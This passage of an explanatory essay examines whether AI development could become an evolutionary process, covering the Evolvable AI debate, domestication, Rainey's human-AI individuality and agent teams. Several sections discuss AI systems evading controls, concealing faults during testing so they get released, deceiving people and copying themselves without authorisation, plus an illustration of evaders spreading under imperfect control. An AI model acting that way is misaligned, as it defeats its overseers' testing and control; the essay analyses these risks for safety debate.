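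In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a cell with a chemically synthesized genome. In 2016 its researchers removed much of the DNA and produced the smallest genome of any self-replicating organism. The cells were alive, but the researchers had copied genes that evolved in nature, so the cells' abilities were little evidence that the institute could design a living thing itself. In Benson-Tilsen's view, language models are similar. A model's ability to write programs is real, but it came from human work, so it is weak evidence that developers know how to produce such abilities independently.

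He agrees that engineers have less to do than evolution did, because genomes contain redundant mechanisms, accidental damage and arbitrary features that engineers would not need to reproduce. But nobody knows which parts can be left out, so the amount of design work that remains is unknown and probably large. Repeating evolution's search would not be an easy way to avoid that work, because its training signal was complicated and took a lot of resources to produce. He expects substitutes that need fewer resources to bring gradual gains but miss the deeper ones.

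Progress would also be hard to judge from the outside. If somebody made droplets of fat that grew and split in two, a video of them would look much more like life than anything made before, but biologists could not tell from the video how far they were from making a synthetic bacterium. Benson-Tilsen thinks many AI benchmarks have the same defect.

This is a good argument against predicting when AGI will arrive from a graph of test scores, but it doesn't support any particular delay, and he doesn't claim that it does. He thinks true synthetic life might take 50 years or might arrive next year, though probably not that soon. He also calls the analogy far from perfect, partly because biologists understand genomes better than anyone understands minds.

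Evidence from research mathematics suggests that AI models can do more than reproduce human results. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in any training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

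OpenAI went further that summer with new results on ten long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computation at its public prices. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that one result concerned a question he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student, which had led to some of his proudest work. Another result was a simple example of a non-sofic group, a mathematical structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. Mathematicians had not known whether any such group existed, so the model had no example to copy. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October make luck an even less likely explanation.

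These results refute the strong version of the copying argument, in which models can only recombine answers people have already found. They also show a way around Erden's barrier. A model can generate attempts that nobody has written and learn from whether they pass a check, so its training data can extend beyond human knowledge. In these cases, the model learned from human text how to find answers, which is much more useful than the answers themselves.

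A weaker version still holds, because a model might be able to solve new problems only with concepts that people had already invented. Willison (2026) quotes a June article in which the mathematician Terence Tao envisions people keeping the creative parts of mathematics while AI does most of the technical work. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail however long it reasoned. Each new concept depends on earlier ones. A person's brain changes as they study, so the early chapters become easy, but a model with fixed parameters would have to work out all the concepts again for every word it wrote.

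One reply is that the model could write explanations suited to itself, condensing a long chain of reasoning into a sentence it could later understand quickly. Byrnes answers that such notes would only be another textbook, but nobody has run the experiment. He also observed that mathematicians had not yet seen models produce useful new conceptual frameworks, but he wrote this in March, before OpenAI's results of August and October. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

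Another weakness of the comparison with bacteria is that a language model can help with AI research, whereas a synthetic bacterium can't help its makers design the next genome. If models have learned from human text how to design learning algorithms, developers could copy human abilities first and solve the design problem afterwards, with the models doing much of the work. The mathematics makes this more plausible, but an open problem in mathematics has a precise statement, and a computer can often check the proof. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what a general intelligence must do, or a program that could confirm that a new design does it.

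## The dispute over whether AI could itself undergo a transition

If AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors, AI development could become an evolutionary process rather than just resemble one. A system that designed good successors would leave more descendants, and its traits would spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that determine what their descendants are like, while people decide which programs get computing power and so which lineages grow. Some biologists fear that people could lose that control and that a new major transition would follow. Others ask whether people and AI could become parts of one individual, as host and bacterium did.

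### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, co-author of the 1995 list of major transitions, published a warning called *Evolvable AI*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, uses the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve by natural selection.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains how AI partly meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers copy models, alter the copies, and keep using the versions that perform best. A new version can inherit parameters, prompts, or an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for a particular job. Developers can also merge two models into one, much as sex combines the genes of two parents.

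The three researchers think the danger depends on who controls the copying. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and decide what reproduces, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an "ecosystem" scenario, programs reproduce by themselves, and those that copy themselves best become common. Tierra was a small, contained example, in which parasites evolved although nobody rewarded them. The researchers argue that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably evolve under such conditions, even among very simple programs.

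They therefore think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than AGI, which they call "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" in a passage quoted in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals far more intelligent than itself, and the first bacteria to release oxygen made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier organisms without intending anything. These examples show that an evolving AI could do great harm without being intelligent. They give less support to the idea that it would keep growing more complex. Rabies is still a simple virus, and the self-copying programs that arose from random code became better at copying and at little else.

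HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives two reasons why breeding AI may be riskier than breeding cattle. The first is that developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI system deceive people or get around their controls, whereas farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. The second reason is that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

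An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the second effect could work. Suppose one program in a million can evade a control that deletes 99.9% of the others each round. The ratio of evaders to others rises 1,000-fold each round, so evaders make up about half the survivors after two rounds and 99.9% after three. If the control deleted only half the others each round, evaders would need 20 rounds to reach half. But the stronger control also leaves only about two of the original million programs after two rounds. A starting population of 10,000 would probably have contained no evaders, and the control would have wiped it out. Imperfect control is therefore most likely to backfire when the population is already large or produces new variants quickly.

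AI could produce new variants very quickly. It could also pass on what it had learned, which organisms mostly cannot do through their genes. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), researchers suggest that a language model could predict what abilities it needed in order to spread, then find existing code that supplied them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated species.

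The three researchers want people to approve every step by which an AI system copies or deploys itself. They would also keep records of where adapters and merged models came from, and test routinely for deception. They are more cautious about the transition itself, since AI still depends on people for its maintenance and companies' deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

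Boudry answered in the same journal in July with a shorter version of his essay. He drew on earlier work with Simon Friederich, which replied to a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market vary, differ in success and pass on their traits. He concluded that natural selection should act on them and tend to make them selfish.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet these minimal conditions, but they think far too many processes meet them. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each dimension measures one way that a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. Empires are some distance from the textbook case because they grow at different rates but have no clear acts of reproduction, and so are most computer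 viruses, because they reproduce but don't mutate. The table applies several of the dimensions to AI.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors and recombination | Possibly copying errors, but also deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from competitors and older, unrelated models |
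| Foresight | None | Designers partly predict what a change will do |

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on foresight, arguing that intelligent agents who direct selection can favor obedience as easily as nature favors aggression. They call this domestication, which *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, defines as human control over reproduction. Dogs have undergone intense selection and are mostly friendly, because people seldom let a dog breed after it has attacked someone. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them roam unsupervised.

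This is a good answer to Hendrycks because it shows that competition alone doesn't make the winners selfish. But a process can differ greatly from textbook natural selection and still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that self-improving AI systems might eventually supply the foresight themselves. Their evolution would then resemble the textbook case even less, but people would have less control over it.

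Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had anticipated part of the argument, objecting that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since countless farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the varieties of crops and dogs. He thinks such diversity makes it less likely that every lineage will evolve the same selfish traits. If criminals select models for their usefulness in attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, not from blind evolution.

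Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind, but breeders with different aims may still favour some of the same traits. Nearly all users favour a model they find agreeable, whether because it helps them or because it flatters them. The distinction between blind selection and breeding also matters more to a biologist than to people attacked by a harmful program, who would be no better off if a criminal had bred it.

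He also denies that greater intelligence makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have surpassed every human player without trying to escape, and he thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs do show that a system can become more capable without developing such a drive. But they provide little evidence about AI agents that can run commands, because a chess program can act only on the board, while an agent may have access to the computers people use to control it.

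Boudry expects some AI systems to "go feral" eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He agrees that they would be hard to eradicate but doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have adapted to each other for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Feral animals and plants are mixed evidence on how well such systems would survive. *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication often leaves organisms less able to survive in the wild, yet many have established themselves there. One reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. Feral AI might likewise keep some of its training, at least at first.

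### What the reply changed

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding AI can go wrong even while people are in charge. Breeders can't fully understand how a complex AI system works, so they judge it by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure.

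In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for behaviour and appearance long before anyone understood genetics. But dogs from one litter differ, and a dangerous dog can attack only the people near it. Identical copies of an AI model would share any hidden fault, and millions of people might be using them before the fault appeared.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive systems could gain influence over people and use it to acquire the ability to reproduce. Boudry says language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in ways learned from their training data. A moth lineage with misleading wing patterns spread because the patterns fooled predators, but Boudry sees no such link between a deployed model's deceptions and its future copies.

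Such a link could exist before deployment, because a model that conceals a fault during testing is more likely to be released and copied than an equally faulty model that reveals it. Boudry points out that companies retrain models when they find deception, but retraining selects only against the deception they find. This kind of selection works the same way whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

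Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI models have copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation, though they acknowledge that the ability did not come from evolution. In April they had written that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, so the reports weaken the case that an ecosystem scenario is remote. But a feral population would also need to keep finding computers to run on, generation after generation, and to pass on differences that affected its success.

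Their comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic works less well. They had asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. They now say they meant only that people knew the routes to a pandemic in advance and could have regulated them better. That may be a reason for regulation, but it isn't evidence that AI is close to escaping human control.

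Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution also causes harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged fossil fuel use and caused tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Yet he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how soon the danger could arise and how far to restrict current research that stays under human control.

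Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess five properties of a system:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting or merging its parts
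- whether rewards, markets or attempts to shut it down favour some variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but it produces new versions only inside a search that people run. Checking each condition separately is therefore more informative than giving the system a single label. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would also require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

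These are sensible rules, but they are mostly yes-or-no conditions and don't measure how close a system is to sustaining itself. A measure from epidemiology might help: R, the average number of working copies that each copy makes without human help. If R stays below 1, the lineage eventually dies out, and one escaped program leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself. That is 2 copies when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing. Evolution can begin to matter even when R is below 1, because each copy is another chance for a variant with a higher R to appear. R would vary with the computers a program could reach, so a laboratory test would give only a rough guide.

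### One individual made of people and AI

The biologist Paul Rainey is more concerned with AI and people becoming inseparable than with AI escaping from people. In any transition in individuality, the new wholes must vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Selection among wholes cannot explain the origin of these properties, because it requires them. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the surroundings can supply them at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

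He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glows red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of each into 60 wells, so that every community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains were still present after 35 rounds.

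Chance makes inheritance unreliable, because a sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community will often contain 45 or 55 green cells instead of 50. Selection between communities still overcame both this noise and the green strain's advantage. The experiment shows that an outside rule can keep two partners together when one would otherwise replace the other. It doesn't show them becoming one individual, because the researchers did all the separating, choosing and transferring throughout. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the next step, in which the partners evolve their own ways of staying together.

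In Rainey's human equivalent of the wells, a law would require everyone to carry a personal AI system, and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Pairs of person and AI would then vary, reproduce and inherit, even though the AI never entered human DNA. If some pairs had more children than others, selection could act on the pair. Rainey suggests that copying from one parent might work best, as with mitochondria, since contributions from both could compete. He calls transitions of this kind "imminently realizable" but considers it very unlikely that human societies will become individuals like beehives, because societies don't produce offspring societies that resemble them.

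Maintaining the inheritance would be harder than writing the law. Suppose that people replace their AI software every six months and that each replacement preserves 90% of what distinguishes one family's system from another's. After 25 years and 50 replacements, only about 0.5% of the difference would remain. If each replacement preserved 99%, about 61% would remain. A company could also erase the differences at once by sending every family the same update. Selection on the pairs would act over human generations, while the AI would change far faster for other reasons.

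Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took up the idea again in 2025, with an AI spread across society instead of a device for each person. They imagine an AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" in the opening of their article, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would supply reproduction and energy, and the AI would be the information centre. The analogy is to the eukaryotic cell, in which the archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterial partner became the mitochondrion.

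People build AI, but the archaeon did not make the bacterium, and both had long reproduced on their own. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is mainly about this difference. In an autogenic transition, a lineage would produce a new component from within itself, and that component would then become part of how the lineage reproduces.

Two cases from biology are partial precedents, though neither involves a manufactured object becoming part of an individual. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have become independent lineages that spread from animal to animal, so a body's own cells can give rise to a separate evolving population, but these cancers remain parasites. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group became the cells that founded new groups. A lineage that arose within the group thus became part of how the group reproduced,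 but all the cells were still of one kind.

Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might become more closely joined.

| Arrangement | What reproduces | What passes to the next generation | Could the pair become an individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that shape society | People | Human traits; the AI keeps its own improvements but has no offspring | Not unless the combination itself begins to reproduce |
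| AI lineages that become partners of people | People and AI, separately at first | Human and AI traits, through two lines that must become linked | Yes, if the two come to reproduce together |
| AI passed from parents to children | People, with a copied AI for each child | Human traits and the contents of the parents' AI | Yes; Rainey considers this the clearest candidate |

Current language models fit the top row. Companies update them and preserve the improvements, but no model has offspring in the evolutionary sense. The models could affect which people have children, for instance by influencing whom they meet, without combining with people into a new evolutionary individual. If AI lineages did reproduce independently, their interests could diverge from people's, and the partnership would need some way to limit conflict, as biological partnerships do.

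Businesses may be a more practical route than families. They vary and compete but, as Rainey says, don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and decisions in an AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the kinds that produced the most successful copies. This could happen much faster than inheritance through families, and the businesses might evolve by natural selection. But employees could still resign, join a competitor and have children without the company's involvement, so the businesses would not be individuals under the stricter definitions, which require that the parts can reproduce only within the whole.

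Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up in control. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and people might likewise become essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried. He notes that many transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable organisms. Those gains would do little to reassure people if they were the parts that lost autonomy.

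Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes a more cautious claim than Rainey did in 2023. It says that it doesn't predict a transition and only clarifies how one could be recognised. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a human-AI pair that evolved as a unit would need further organisation before it thought as one. The proposal doesn't imply that the combination would be more intelligent, so it gives the merger claim about AGI little support. The mitochondrion's ancestor brought its host a chemistry that had evolved separately, whereas today's AI learned much of what it can do from people.

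### Whether teams of agents are becoming individuals

The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the teams of AI agents that people have started to run as early higher-level units. But according to Open Forum, similar reorganisations happen on a smaller scale throughout ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the word "symbiogenesis" to agents that combine a language model with search, memory and tools for running code. The word suits a union of unlike parts, but a search tool can't give up independent reproduction by joining an agent, because it never reproduced.

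In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI progress increasingly depends on generating new data, and that interaction among agents can provide it. For example, programs that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II trained against one another, so each program's improvement gave the others a new problem. The essay includes major transitions among the social processes that have made natural intelligence more powerful, but its examples from AI support the value of competition and learning from others, which don't require the agents to merge into a new individual.

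Teams of AI agents divide labour, so that one may plan, another write code and a third check it. In a body, such specialisation is hard to undo. A skin cell, for example, can't take over the work of a neuron. But agents in a team often run on the same model with different instructions, so an operator can swap their roles by changing a few lines of text. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's description of systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity". Such a team may exist only until its task ends.

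Relatedness reduces conflict among the cells of a body because a cell that gives up reproduction still helps copies of its genes to spread. Being identical doesn't reduce conflict among AI models in this way, because an agent that does its share of the work gains no descendants by it, either directly or through its identical copies. Whether it cooperates depends on its training and instructions.

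Cooperation could also fail without rivalry between the agents. If each agent in a team relies on another to check the work, all of them may check less, and a problem may pass from one to the next until it is too late to fix. An operator could respond by making one agent responsible for safety. This would be a little like the policing that limits conflict in insect colonies, except that a person would impose it, not the team. The failure also wouldn't be a conflict of interest in the biological sense, since no agent gains offspring by neglecting its work.

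Conflict could appear when agents serve different people. In a hypothetical example, ten users share a resource, and taking an extra unit gives one user a benefit of 1 but causes a loss of 3, split equally among all ten. An agent that serves only that user will take the unit because the user gains 0.7 after their 0.3 share of the loss, even though the group loses 2 overall. An agent that serves all ten will leave it. This single agent avoids the conflict by replacing the separate agents, so its success is not an example of separate agents becoming a whole.

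The comparison with individuals is weakest on reproduction. An operator can copy a whole team, and the copy inherits its roles, prompts and shared notes. The Darwin Gödel Machine came a little closer to reproduction, because an agent that had evolved a simple division of labour could pass it on to its descendants in their code. But a search that people had set up did the copying, and anyone could still copy and use the underlying models separately. A team would be more like an individual if developers trained several models together until none could work without the others, and then copied them only as a set. Even then, the set would be a domesticated individual, because it would reproduce only when people chose to copy it.
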